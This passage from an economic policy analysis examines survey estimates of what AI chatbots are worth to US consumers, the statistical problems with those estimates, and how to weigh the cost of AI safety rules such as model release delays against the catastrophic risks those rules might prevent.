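Each doubling of the limit raises the total by about 60%. Statisticians have long known about this weakness. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) write in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* that models based on the logarithm of the price produce a median, but the mean is often extremely sensitive to the assumed curve and can be undefined. Kerr tried several curves in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions* and found that the median hardly changed while the mean varied widely.

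Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their limit conservative because counting values above $500 would raise the estimate. Ready and Hu (1995), in *Statistical Approaches to the Fat Tail Problem for Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, also treat an average limited in this way as a lower bound on the true average, and warn that estimates extending beyond the data tend to vary widely. Some limit is necessary, because without one the curve implies that almost 7 million Americans would turn down $10,000 to go without AI for a month, when only a few business owners might plausibly do so.

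The curve may already be too high at $500. It implies that about 18% of users would refuse that sum, but the researchers report that 12% did. Roughly 270 people saw each offer, so chance would rarely produce a gap that large. If the share refusing fell in a straight line from the curve's 24% at $200 to 12% at $500, the average would be about $118. The difference is small below the limit, but a steeper fall would make the $1,000 and $2,000 rows much too high. The 12% could also be left over from the earlier survey, in which 12.2% refused the top offer of $400. The paper appears to contain other old figures, so it would help if the researchers published the refusal share for each of the seven offers, which appear only as points on a chart.

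### The answers without a curve

Collis lists the refusal shares for the earlier survey, so anyone can calculate an average from them without choosing a formula. In that survey, 27.5% refused $150 and 12.2% refused $400, with no offers in between. If raising an offer never makes people less willing to accept it, the share refusing $250 must lie between 12.2% and 27.5%. Using the lower share for the whole interval gives its smallest possible contribution to the average, and using the higher share gives the largest. A straight line between the two points gives the midpoint of those contributions.

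| Range of offers | Smallest contribution to the average | Midpoint | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | $8.90 | $9.55 | $10.19 |
| $20 to $55 | $9.94 | $12.34 | $14.74 |
| $55 to $150 | $26.13 | $26.55 | $26.98 |
| $150 to $400 | $30.50 | $49.63 | $68.75 |
| Total | about $75 | about $98 | about $121 |

The midpoint is the $98 that Collis reports. Half of it comes from the last range, where the researchers know only that values fall between its two ends. For the 99 million users of July 2025, the bounds give a national total between $89 billion and $143 billion, excluding any value above $400.

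Because the high offers are so far apart, the people who happened to see them have far more influence on the estimate than everyone else. If the July 2025 sample was split evenly, about 213 people saw each offer. One more person refusing $150 would have raised the national total by almost $1 billion, compared with about $8 million for one more person refusing $1.

Lewis, Richardson and Whitehead (2024), in *Fat Tails, Flat Tails, and Willingness to Pay*, compared several such calculations on 120 sets of survey data. The most cautious, the Turnbull estimator, is the lower bound in the table. The Kriström estimator joins the points with straight lines and extends the last line until it reaches zero. For the earlier AI survey, that happens at about $600, which raises the midpoint estimate by $12 to $110. Lewis, Richardson and Whitehead prefer an adjusted version, in which the final line starts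 at the highest offer but has the average slope across all the offers. That gives $106, or about $126 billion a year.

In the AI data, the two estimates are somewhat closer than average. The Kriström figure is 1.46 times the Turnbull figure, compared with an average ratio of 1.62 in the 118 data sets that remain after removing two extreme ones. In the worst data set, the ratio was over 36.

However, the AI researchers were lucky to have stopped at $400 rather than $150. The refusal share hardly fell between $55 and $150, from 28.4% to 27.5%. If $150 had been the highest offer, counting value only up to that amount would have given an average of $48. The Kriström line would have been almost level, reaching zero only at about $3,050, and the average would have been about $450. The adjusted version would have given $71, which is much more sensible but still below the $98 that the researchers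 found by offering $400.

### Fat tails in other surveys

Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, use "fat tails" for surveys in which many people still say yes at the highest prices and the share who say yes falls slowly as the price rises. In about 60% of the 86 studies they reviewed, at least a fifth of respondents agreed to pay the highest price in at least one version of the survey. In surveys that offer compensation, the equivalent is the share who refuse the largest sum. That share is 12% in the AI surveys, so their tails are thinner than most.

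To find out where a tail ends, Parsons and Myers asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware to vote on a program to protect the red knot, a migratory shorebird. Each person saw one price, a one-time household tax of between $25 and $10,000. The researchers expected support to fall to zero at the top of this range, but 23% of the people who saw $10,000 voted yes. The average value per household was $102 using only prices up to $200, $533 using prices up to $2,000, and $2,254 using all the data. The median was $89 whichever limit they chose.

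The largest average implies that residents of two states would pay more than $15 billion for a bird that only 12% of respondents had heard of. Parsons and Myers did not believe this figure, and they think fat tails occur because respondents do not treat the price as real. They think this probably also affects answers at lower prices, where it is harder to see. Dropping the highest prices therefore hides the problem without solving it, and they deny that the resulting figure is truly conservative.

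This challenges Brynjolfsson and colleagues' view that the $500 limit is conservative. The limit is conservative only if most of the people who refused $500 really valued AI at $500 or more.

Other researchers found similar effects by removing top prices after the fact. Parsons and Myers describe a study of migratory birds by Desvousges and colleagues in which dropping the $1,000 price reduced the average to 48% of its original value in one version and 34% in another. In McFadden and Leonard's study of the value of wilderness areas, dropping the highest price, $2,000, reduced the average to 54%. Similarly, if the March 2026 calculation for the AI survey stopped at $200, the second-highest offer, the average would be about $65, or 52% of the published figure.

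Even the random assignment of prices can change the estimate. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates*, published in the Journal of the American Statistical Association, simulated 200 yes/no surveys of the same people, whose values were already known from a payment card and who answered consistently with those values. The estimates varied widely just because different people received different prices. In a brown bear survey described by Lewis and colleagues, 6% of people said yes at each of the two highest prices. If one fewer person had said yes at the top price, the point at which the Kriström line reaches zero would have jumped from $612 to $3,650, and the estimate would have roughly doubled.

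### People who would quit for a dollar

In the earlier AI survey, 44% of users said they would give up AI for a month for $1. Raising the offer to $20 persuaded only another 14%. By this measure, AI was worth $1 a month or less to nearly half of the people in the national count of users.

Many of the people who would accept $1 probably use AI rarely and would not miss it. Others may not have taken the hypothetical offer seriously, or may have thought they only had to give up one tool. It is also easy to say yes when nobody will check. Whatever the reason, their answers contribute almost nothing to the average directly, since each adds at most $1 to the total.

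In the fitted curve, though, users who place almost no value on AI can indirectly raise the estimated average. The formula has a single number, b, for the spread of values at both ends. When many people accept tiny sums, b has to be small, and a small b also means that many people refuse large ones.

For March 2026, the curve implies that 27% of users would quit for $1. If only 10% would do so and the median stayed at $11.48, b would be 0.90 and the average up to $500 would be $51 instead of $124.50. The national total would fall from $172 billion to about $71 billion, even though fewer people would be indifferent to AI.

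This is a flaw in the formula, because we can't learn what an enthusiast would turn down from someone who doesn't care about AI. The researchers could avoid it by treating people who place almost no value on AI as a separate group and fitting the curve to everyone else, or by using the straight-line method, in which answers at $1 have no effect on the estimate at $400. Either would be a useful check on the March result.

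### People who refuse $500

The 12% at the other end of the curve, who refused $500, add at least 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the average of $124.50, or about $83 billion to the national total. About 270 people saw the $500 offer, so this 12% was about 33 people.

Refusing $500 can be reasonable. If AI saves someone an hour every working day, it saves about 21 hours a month, worth just over $500 at $24 an hour. Almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, and 12% estimated that it supported more than half of their work. The share who refused $500 was also 12%, but this may be a coincidence, because the paper does not report whether the heaviest users at work were the ones who refused. Comparing the two groups would show whether the highest valuations came from people who rely on AI for their work.

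Disbelief is another possible reason. In the red knot survey, a third of the people who saw a $10,000 tax thought their household would end up paying less. When Parsons and Myers replaced the stated tax with the amount each person expected to pay, the highest average fell from $2,254 to $1,508. Separately, they gave less weight to people who were unsure of their vote, which lowered the original $2,254 to $1,030. The AI survey could test for the same problem by asking respondents whether they believed the offer and how sure they were of their answer.

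Real money reduces these doubts, but some people may still not give a usable answer. In the online Facebook auction, 145 people declined to name any price, and another 41 asked for more than $50,000. Corrigan and colleagues left out all 186, about 17% of participants, when they calculated the average of $1,921. If these people belong in the top half, the median rises from $100 to $200, but the average is unknown. A single usable bid can also change the average a lot. In a smaller auction with 122 students and others on a college campus, one person asked for $1,500 to leave Facebook for a week, which accounted for $12 of the $39 average.

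The AI survey's limit at least prevents one person from having that much influence. To learn more about the top of the curve, the researchers need more offers there. Parsons and Myers recommend setting many of the prices high, since most of the value lies at that end. For AI, that could mean adding offers of $300, $750, $1,500 and $3,000 and showing them to more people than the small offers. Each respondent sees only one offer, so the new offers would not affect anyone's answer to the old ones.

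This design has a drawback. Parsons and Myers cite earlier work by Barbara Kanninen and Bengt Kriström, which found that yes/no models fit the answers better when prices cluster around the expected average. A survey that aims to measure the typical user's value should therefore use different offers from one that aims to measure the national total. Very high offers would also test the method. If the share refusing fell to 2% at $3,000, the large values would look believable and the researchers could stop worrying about the limit. If 12% still refused, most of them would probably not be weighing the money at all.

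### When to use the average and when the median

Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it needs the average. Suppose five people would want $1, $5, $12, $100 and $500 to go without a chatbot for a month. Their total loss would be $618, or $123.60 each on average. A rule that took the chatbot away for that month and prevented $200 of harm would cost $418 more than it saved. An analyst who multiplied the median, $12, by five would put the loss at $60 and wrongly approve the rule.

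For the same reason, the $16 billion figure is too low to be a cautious estimate of what Americans would lose. It would be correct only if every user valued AI at $11.48, so a regulator who used it would ignore nearly all of the loss to people who depend on AI.

The median, unlike the average, shows what payment a majority would accept. Three of the five users would take $12 for the month, so they would vote for a ban that came with a $12 payment, even though the other two would lose much more than that. Parsons and Myers think the median may help predict the result of a vote, but that cost-benefit analysis and damage claims need averages.

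The median doesn't depend on the researchers' limit, but it can be imprecise when the curve is nearly level around the halfway point. In the earlier survey, 50.6% refused $3 and 46.5% refused $7. If two more people in every hundred had refused each offer, the median would have been about $5.10 instead of $3.40. Reaching the March 2026 median of $11.48 would have taken almost six more in every hundred at every offer, a much larger shift than chance normally produces.

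## What a safety rule would take from consumers

The $172 billion estimate is what AI users would want to be paid to give up every AI tool for a year, but hardly any proposed safety rule would take away every tool. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to hold back its new GPT-5.6 models while officials looked into security risks, and ChatGPT users kept using the older models. In a case like this, consumers lose the difference in value between the AI they would have had and the AI they still have.

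### From the total to the part at stake

To estimate that difference, an analyst needs to know how many people a rule affects, how much worse off it leaves each of them, and for how long:

loss = N × (V − W) × T.

A rule's cost to consumers is N × (V − W) × T, where N is the number of users affected, V is what AI would be worth to each of them per month without the rule, W is the monthly worth of the best AI they can still use, and T is the number of months the rule affects them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to imagine losing all AI tools, which sets W at zero, and multiplied the monthly value by 115 million users and 12 months. Most rules would affect fewer users for less time and leave them with AI worth nearly as much to them.

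According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026. Three days later the government barred non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell citizens from other users, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

In the March 2026 survey, 18.7% of AI users used Claude, which would be about 21.6 million Americans. If all AI had been unavailable to them for those 19 days, they would have lost about $1.7 billion in value. But the order covered only Anthropic's newest models, and other companies' chatbots were still running. If Fable 5 was worth $5 a month more to these users than the next best tool, they lost about $67 million.

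The terms of the formula differ from one kind of rule to another.

| Rule | Users affected | Monthly loss per user | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Everyone who would use the new model | Value of the new model minus value of the current one | The time that approval adds |
| Suspension of one model | People who use that model | Value of the model minus value of the nearest rival | Until the company fixes the fault |
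| Ban on a feature | People who use the feature | Value of the feature minus value of other ways to do the task | Permanent |
| Limit on how fast AI improves | All users | A gap that widens each month | As long as the limit lasts |

The cost of banning a feature is the easiest to get badly wrong. About 36% of respondents used AI to make images or video, which suggests about 42 million people nationally. An agency that multiplied 42 million by $124.50 a month would put the cost of banning AI images at $62 billion a year. Most of that value comes from letters, recipes and other uses the ban would not affect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear difference in value between people who made images or video and people who didn't, so the true figure is probably far lower. It could still be above zero, because people who make images may get less value from AI's other uses.

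### A three-month delay to new models

Suppose a rule makes every developer wait three months before releasing new models. The cost to consumers would be a quarter of $172 billion, or $43 billion, only if they had no AI at all for those three months.

A better estimate uses the change in value over time. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average sum that users wanted for a month without AI rose from $98 to $124.50. If new models caused the whole rise, and the next ones would bring a similar gain, a three-month delay would cost

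$26.50 × 115.33 million × 3 = about $9.2 billion.

The loss is the same $9.2 billion whether the gain arrives in one release or several, because users lose three months of each improvement if every release comes three months late.

| Assumption | Monthly loss per user | Cost of a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Users lose all AI | $124.50 | $43 billion |
| Users lose the gain from July 2025 to March 2026 | $26.50 | $9 billion |
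| Users lose the gain from March to July 2026 | none | nothing |

The last row comes from the group's July 2026 survey, in which the average value per user was slightly lower than in March. Chance alone can move the difference between two surveys of this size by about $17 in either direction, so the surveys could have missed a real gain worth up to $6 billion over three months. The decline therefore doesn't show that consumers lose nothing by waiting for new models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.6 for general release on July 9, so July respondents had used the newest models for a few weeks at most.

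Better models may also do little for the typical user. The Center for AI Safety reports that Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance work, about double the next best model's share. That is a large gain for someone who hands whole projects to AI, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a recipe may not notice it.

The $9 billion estimate depends on several other assumptions. Part of the rise in value probably came from people learning to use AI, which would continue during a delay. If learning explains half of the rise, the cost falls to $4.6 billion. The cost would also be lower if part of the rise only reflects the higher top offer in 2026. It could be higher because better models may attract new users, who would lose the whole value of AI rather than an improvement. If new models caused all the growth in the national total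 from $116 billion to $172 billion, including the growth in users, a three-month delay would cost $14 billion.

The survey also asked people about losing tools they already had while everyone else kept theirs, whereas a delay keeps everyone from getting tools that nobody has yet. Both differences probably make the $9 billion figure too high, for reasons given in earlier sections.

### Approval before release

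Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a bill of this kind, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026 (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). It would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

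If they are right, the bill's cost to consumers depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what would happen without the bill. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to what it called a "small group of trusted partners" on June 26, with the general release due 13 days later. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that a leading developer had held back its best model. A similar delay for all users would cost about $1.3 billion, if GPT-5.6 brought as much improvement as all the new models between July 2025 and March 2026. A three-month approval process would cost $9 billion compared with no government intervention, and about $8 billion compared with the 13-day delay. If the new process took no longer than the present one, it would cost consumers nothing extra.

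Few people know what the present process is. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can share models with the government 30 days before release (Holmberg 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). But in October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. One question still open, according to Conner (2026) in a *Lawfare* article on what amounts to a federal licensing system, is which models are covered.

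A 30-day review need not delay a release by 30 days. If a developer shares a model while its own staff are still testing it, users may wait no longer than they would have without the review. If the developer has finished testing and the review adds a full month, the cost is about $3 billion on the same generous assumptions. OpenAI's complaint that the process "keeps the best tools" from the public is therefore right in principle, but its importance depends on how many days the review adds.

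A rule that delays every new model by three months costs consumers more than a single delay, because they stay three months behind for as long as the rule lasts. At the 2025–26 pace of improvement, those three months are worth about $10 a month to each user, or roughly $14 billion a year in total.

Limits on the pace of development could cost consumers even more. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would let the government require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. If such a limit halved the rate at which AI becomes more valuable to its users, the cost would be about $14 billion in the first year and $41 billion in the second, because the gap between what people have and what they could have had would widen every month. The calculation assumes that value would otherwise have kept rising by $26.50 every eight months, which the July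 survey gives some reason to doubt.

### Switching between tools

If a rule affects one company, its users can move to another. The average respondent in March 2026 used 2.6 AI products, and one in ten used five or more. ChatGPT was the most popular, at 81%, followed by Gemini at 55%. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI, which fits the card data showing that customers switch readily when a rival releases a better model.

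These figures leave out the cost of switching. A user may have months of saved conversations in one chatbot, or a small business may have built its customer service on one company's model. These costs fall mostly in the first few weeks, so an analyst should count them once, not every month.

When a rule covers every company's models, consumers can't avoid the loss by switching to a competitor. If a licensing regime delays every new model by three months, consumers lose the full value of the improvements during that time. If only some models need approval, people can switch to those that don't, so they lose less. The safety benefit may also be smaller, because some of the risk remains when people switch to less carefully tested models.

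### Counting income twice

If part of the money people asked for replaces lost earnings, adding the survey figure to a forecast of lost output counts those earnings twice.

A freelance bookkeeper's chatbot might save her enough time to take on an extra client, who pays $300 a month. She also enjoys using it to plan meals, which is worth $10 a month to her. She would want $310 to give up the chatbot for a month. A forecast of lost output would also include the client's $300, so adding that forecast to her $310 gives $610, almost twice the real loss.

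Suppose an employee on a fixed salary produces an extra $300 of work each month with AI, and his employer keeps the gain. He would want only $10 a month to give up AI, because he would lose its help with his own meal planning. Adding the two figures gives the correct total of $310. The overlap therefore depends on who keeps the extra income, and the survey didn't collect that information. Dropping everyone who uses AI at work would also exclude the value of their personal uses, such as meal planning.

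Researchers could avoid most of the double counting by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI outside their paid work, since the output forecast already covers paid work. Until someone does this, an analyst has to guess how much of the survey value is lost earnings. If lost earnings made up a third of the $9 billion cost of a delay, the analyst would add about $6 billion to the output forecast.

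When adding companies' losses to the cost of a rule, the analyst should count lost profit rather than lost revenue, because a developer that loses a subscriber paying $20 a month also saves the cost of running the model for her. If she takes her $20 to a rival, most of the first company's loss is the rival's gain.

### What the surveys leave out

The largest omission is AI's value to businesses. When an insurer uses AI to process claims, the insurer or its customers gain, but someone answering a question about giving up ChatGPT is unlikely to think of that. New models may also matter more to businesses than to households. Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers bring in only a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, which implies that suspending Anthropic's best model would mainly affect customers the survey doesn't cover.

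A safety rule could also delay scientific advances. If a new model would help researchers find a treatment worth $40 billion a year to patients, a three-month delay in the treatment would cost $10 billion, more than the entire estimate for consumers. A rule that delayed the model might not delay the treatment by as much, because the treatment would also have to go through clinical trials, which take years and may hold it up for other reasons.

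A regulator can reduce these losses by giving some users early access, as OpenAI did with its trusted partners. Hospitals and laboratories could use a model under supervision while the public waited. This would reduce the unmeasured loss without changing the consumer estimate.

Survey respondents can't say what they would pay for a use that no one has thought of. This matters little if a rule only delays new uses briefly, but it matters more if the rule permanently bans a capability, because the ban may rule out uses that would have become valuable later.

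The survey covers only Americans, although Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide. The researchers acknowledge that the survey also leaves out some of AI's costs. An analyst who adds the missing benefits but not the missing costs will overstate the rule's cost.

### Whether rules make AI more valuable

A safety rule could also increase what consumers gain from AI. Someone who doesn't trust a chatbot with medical questions might start asking them if an independent body had tested it. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the British government commissioned, found that greater trust could offset some of the costs of regulation. In the consultancy's model, people who trust AI more buy more of it and share more data, which makes firms more productive. The consultancy calls the finding indicative because it had little evidence on how regulation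 affects trust.

To make up within a year for a delay that cost consumers $9.2 billion, a rule would have to raise AI's value to each current user by about $6.60 a month (5%), or draw in about 6 million new users who valued AI as much as the average user does. The second is less likely, because people who have avoided AI so far would probably value it less.

There is little evidence that approval rules would have either effect. A Pew Research Center study cited by the Center for AI Safety found that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, so many Americans might welcome a slower pace, but they would not necessarily use AI more. A rule could even reduce trust if people took a licensing requirement as a sign that chatbots are dangerous.

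An analyst who counts a gain in trust must also avoid counting the same benefit twice. Suppose a rule halves the number of people whom chatbots mislead about their medicines. Users may value the chatbot more because it is safer, and the analyst may also count the avoided injuries as harm prevented. To the extent that users considered those injuries when valuing the chatbot, both entries measure the same improvement.

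### What official analyses have counted

Official work on AI rules has paid far more attention to what companies spend on compliance than to what users lose. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the EU's AI Act, acknowledges that AI has strong potential to benefit society. But the study the Commission ordered to support the assessment calculated only compliance costs, according to Frontier Economics, so it had no estimate of consumer surplus.

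Even this narrow figure led to a dispute over whether it applied to all AI investment or only part of it. According to a summary by DataGuidance, the study put the cost of compliance at 17% of AI investment. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank, used the Commission's material to estimate the act's cost to Europe's economy, and newspapers reported a figure of $36 billion. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the think tank had greatly overstated the cost, because the act's main requirements apply only to high-risk uses of AI. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute that led the study, also responded publicly to the headlines.

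The official's objection is sound. If a tenth of AI investment goes into high-risk systems, applying the 17% to all of it overstates the cost tenfold. Dividing $172 billion by four to estimate the cost of a three-month delay is the same mistake, and it overstates the cost almost fivefold.

Frontier Economics came closer to measuring what users would lose. It compared two options, a new AI regulator and changes to existing regulators' rules, with having no AI-specific rules. Its researchers wrote that they would ideally have included lost consumer surplus, but they lacked the data and used the change in AI companies' revenue instead.

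They explained that revenue misses the loss to people who keep buying at a higher price and overstates the loss to people who can easily switch to something else. They thought that AI was hard to replace, so their figures were probably too low. Their view is more plausible for a rule that removes AI altogether than for one that delays a single model.

The revenue figure has a larger gap for chatbots because it leaves out households. The researchers started from the £16.7 billion that British businesses spent on AI in 2020. They assumed that 60% of this went to outside developers and that 78% of that share stayed in Britain, which gives £7.8 billion. A rule that took a free chatbot away from millions of people at home would not reduce this measure of the market, although those people might want billions of pounds in compensation.

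The Stanford surveys could fill that gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that reports by the White House, the Federal Reserve, the US Senate and the British Treasury have featured Collis's research. But an agency can't just copy the total into its analysis. It would need to survey consumers about the change its own rule would cause, such as using last year's models for three more months.

Frontier Economics concluded that banning AI systems would reduce the value of the market far more than any other measure it modeled, and advised the government to target bans carefully at harmful outcomes. It could not quantify the harm the rules would prevent, so it discussed that harm qualitatively and asked readers not to rely on the numbers alone.

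## How an error in the benefit figure changes the verdict

Estimates of what a three-month delay to new AI models would cost American consumers differ by a factor of almost eleven. The cost is $43 billion if consumers lose all AI during the delay and $9.2 billion if they lose only the improvement from the new models. It is $4 billion if they lose all AI but the analyst uses the median valuation instead of the average. For each estimate, an agency can calculate how much harm the delay would have to prevent to offset the cost, then judge whether it could plausibly prevent that much.

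### The break-even calculation

Suppose a rule costs L and lowers the probability of a disaster that would kill N people. If r is the fall in probability and V is the value of a statistical life, the rule saves r × N lives on average, which are worth r × N × V. It breaks even when

r = L / (N × V).

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, kept up to date) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure, calculated by adjusting a 2012 value of $9.1 million for inflation and real income growth.

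Preventing a disaster that kills 10 million Americans, about eight times as many as Covid-19 did, is worth $142 trillion at the official VSL. To break even, a delay that costs $43 billion would have to lower the probability of that disaster by 30 in 100,000. The reduction needed is 6.5 in 100,000 if the delay costs $9.2 billion and 2.8 in 100,000 if it costs $4 billion. At $9.2 billion, each American would give up $27 to lower their own risk of dying by about 2 in a million.

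The size of the disaster matters much more than the choice of cost estimate:

| Deaths in the disaster | Delay costs $43 billion | Delay costs $9.2 billion | Delay costs $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | impossible | 65% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 0.65% | 0.28% |
| 10 million | 0.03% | 0.0065% | 0.0028% |
| 340 million (every American) | 0.0009% | 0.0002% | 0.00008% |

These costs include only consumers' losses. Adding the losses of developers and businesses would raise the thresholds, and counting injuries and property damage would lower them. A permanent rule that delayed every new model by three months would cost about $14 billion a year, so it would have to lower the probability of the 10-million-death disaster by about 1 in 10,000 every year.

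### When a wrong cost figure matters

The amount of risk a delay must prevent to be justified is proportional to its cost to consumers. If the true cost is half the estimate, the delay needs to prevent only half as much risk. The verdict changes only if the risk it actually prevents lies between those two amounts.

Three officials might disagree about how much a three-month delay would reduce the risk of the 10-million-death disaster. An official who thinks it would cut the probability by 1 in 1,000 should support the delay even if it costs $43 billion, and one who thinks the cut would be 1 in a million should oppose it even if it costs $4 billion. Only the official who thinks the cut would be 1 in 10,000 needs to know which estimate is right, because she should support the delay at $9.2 billion and oppose it at $43 billion.

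An official will be unsure how much the delay would cut the risk, so a cost-benefit analysis uses the average of the possibilities. Suppose she thinks that cuts of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million are all equally likely. The average is about 1 in 450, and the delay passes easily at any of the three costs. If she drops 1 in 100 as unrealistic, the average falls to 1 in 3,600, and the delay just fails at $43 billion but passes at $9.2 billion. If she also drops 1 in 1,000, the average is 1 in 27,000, and the delay passes only at $4 billion. These two judgments about risk, which she cannot check, affect the verdict as much as the whole dispute over the surveys does.

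She also needs to be confident that the delay reduces risk at all. The delay could raise the probability of a disaster if it let less careful developers catch up. An increase of 6.5 in 100,000 would do as much damage as the $9.2 billion loss to consumers, and she would not detect it even if the survey were twice as accurate.

The survey figure matters more for ordinary harms, because a rule's costs and benefits are often similar in size. Suppose criminals use voice-cloning tools to steal $3 billion a year, and an identity check for all users would cut the thefts by a fifth. If the analyst gives no weight to the thieves' gains, the check saves $600 million a year. With 20 million users, it breaks even at a cost of $2.50 per user per month. If the true cost is $2 but a survey puts it at $4, the agency will reject a good rule. Police reports and bank records also give the agency a reasonable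 idea of how much fraud there is, so the estimate of the cost to consumers may be the less reliable part of the calculation.

### Compensation on one side, payment on the other

The AI surveys measure willingness to accept (WTA), but the VSL mostly measures willingness to pay (WTP). For other goods, WTA is typically about three times WTP, so an analysis that uses WTA for the tool and WTP for safety favors the tool.

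Suppose 5 million people use a chatbot feature that advises them on combining medicines. Each would want $12 a month to give it up but would pay $4 a month to keep it. Banning the feature would prevent 35 deaths a year, a benefit worth $497 million at the official VSL. The ban fails the cost-benefit test if the users' loss is measured by WTA, which puts it at $720 million a year, but passes if it is measured by WTP, which puts it at $240 million.

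The ban also passes if the analyst uses WTA for both. If people want three times as much to accept a risk as they would pay to avoid it, the VSL rises to $42.6 million and preventing the 35 deaths is worth about $1.5 billion. The table shows how many deaths a year the ban would have to prevent under each combination.

| | Safety valued by WTP | Safety valued by WTA |
|---|---|---|
| Feature valued by WTP | 17 | 6 |
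| Feature valued by WTA | 51 | 17 |

Valuing convenience and safety with the same measure gives the same answer whichever measure is used, as long as the gap between the two measures is equally wide for both. If one measure is used for convenience and the other for safety, the two possible pairings give results that differ by a factor of nine.

Mixing the measures can be correct if the choice depends on legal rights, as Carson also thinks. If users have a right to the feature, the analysis should use their WTA and everyone else's WTP for safety, which gives 51 deaths. If people have a right to safety, it should use users' WTP and everyone else's WTA, which gives 6. An agency that combines a Stanford survey with the official VSL has in effect assumed a right to use the feature, probably without discussing it.

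The real asymmetry may be smaller or larger than this example implies. Many VSL estimates come from the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs. This pay may not measure WTA, even though workers accept it in exchange for risk, because people choosing between two jobs own neither and so are more like the "choosers" in the mug experiments than the sellers. The gaps between WTA and WTP are widest for health and safety, so WTA for a risk of death could be more than three times WTP.

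### Small probabilities and large disasters

An agency could avoid using the VSL by asking people directly what they would pay for a lower chance of an AI disaster. But people answering surveys tend to handle small probabilities badly. Suppose one group offers $30 each to cut the probability of the 10-million-death disaster by 1 in 10,000, and another group offers the same $30 for a cut of 1 in a million. If each group's answer were typical of all Americans, the first would imply a VSL of about $10 million and the second would imply one of about $1 billion. An agency using the second figure would approve almost any rule.

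The official VSL may instead be too low. It comes from risks people face one at a time, such as a fall from a roof or a car crash. If 10 million people died together, the survivors would also lose hospitals, employers and a working government, and the VSL doesn't include those losses.

Another common objection, that the VSL applies only to small risks, matters less here because the delay changes each person's risk by only about 2 in a million. The disaster is enormous, but that change is smaller than those transport agencies routinely value. The VSL doesn't carry over to large risks because someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying can't pay $7.1 million to avoid a 1 in 2 chance.

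Surveys that put a price on AI safety are hard to find, and polls usually ask what people support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters polled in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute says that when respondents had to choose between policies, they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative.

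These answers show that the idea is popular, but respondents give up nothing by choosing a policy in a poll. Voters who want mandatory standards might be unwilling to wait three months for better models, or they might happily wait a year.

Researchers could ask people to vote on a delay after telling them how long the wait would be and how much it would reduce the risk. Because people would weigh the loss and the gain together, the question avoids the mismatch between WTA and WTP. Separate groups should see reductions of different sizes. If a cut of 1 in 10,000 gets no more support than a cut of 1 in a million, the agency should not use the results to decide how long the delay should be.

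### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has studied the same trade-off with mathematical models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, asked how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Another year is worth the risk as long as

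δ × v ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today. A VSL of $10 million spread over 40 remaining years makes each year worth $250,000, and he puts average consumption at around $40,000. Since 1% × 6 is less than 10%, people should start using the AI. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

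The stopping point depends on how fast extra money loses its value. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, v rises so slowly that people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer and have run a 1 in 3 risk of extinction. If extra money loses value faster, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whatever the coefficient, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

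In a more detailed version, society decides once whether to accept a single risk of extinction in return for raising growth from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 35% for a coefficient close to 1, 4.9% for a coefficient of 2 and 1.9% for a coefficient of 3. Infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because well-being has an upper limit in these cases. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise much further, to 29% for a coefficient of 2 and 26.5% for a coefficient of 3.

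Jones measures AI's benefit by future consumption and longer lives, so the value of today's chatbots to their users hardly matters in his model. The Stanford group's survey estimate of $172 billion comes to about $500 per American, or 0.9% of average consumption. At the rates Jones assumes, AI would raise consumption by that much in six weeks, so dividing the estimate by three would barely change his results.

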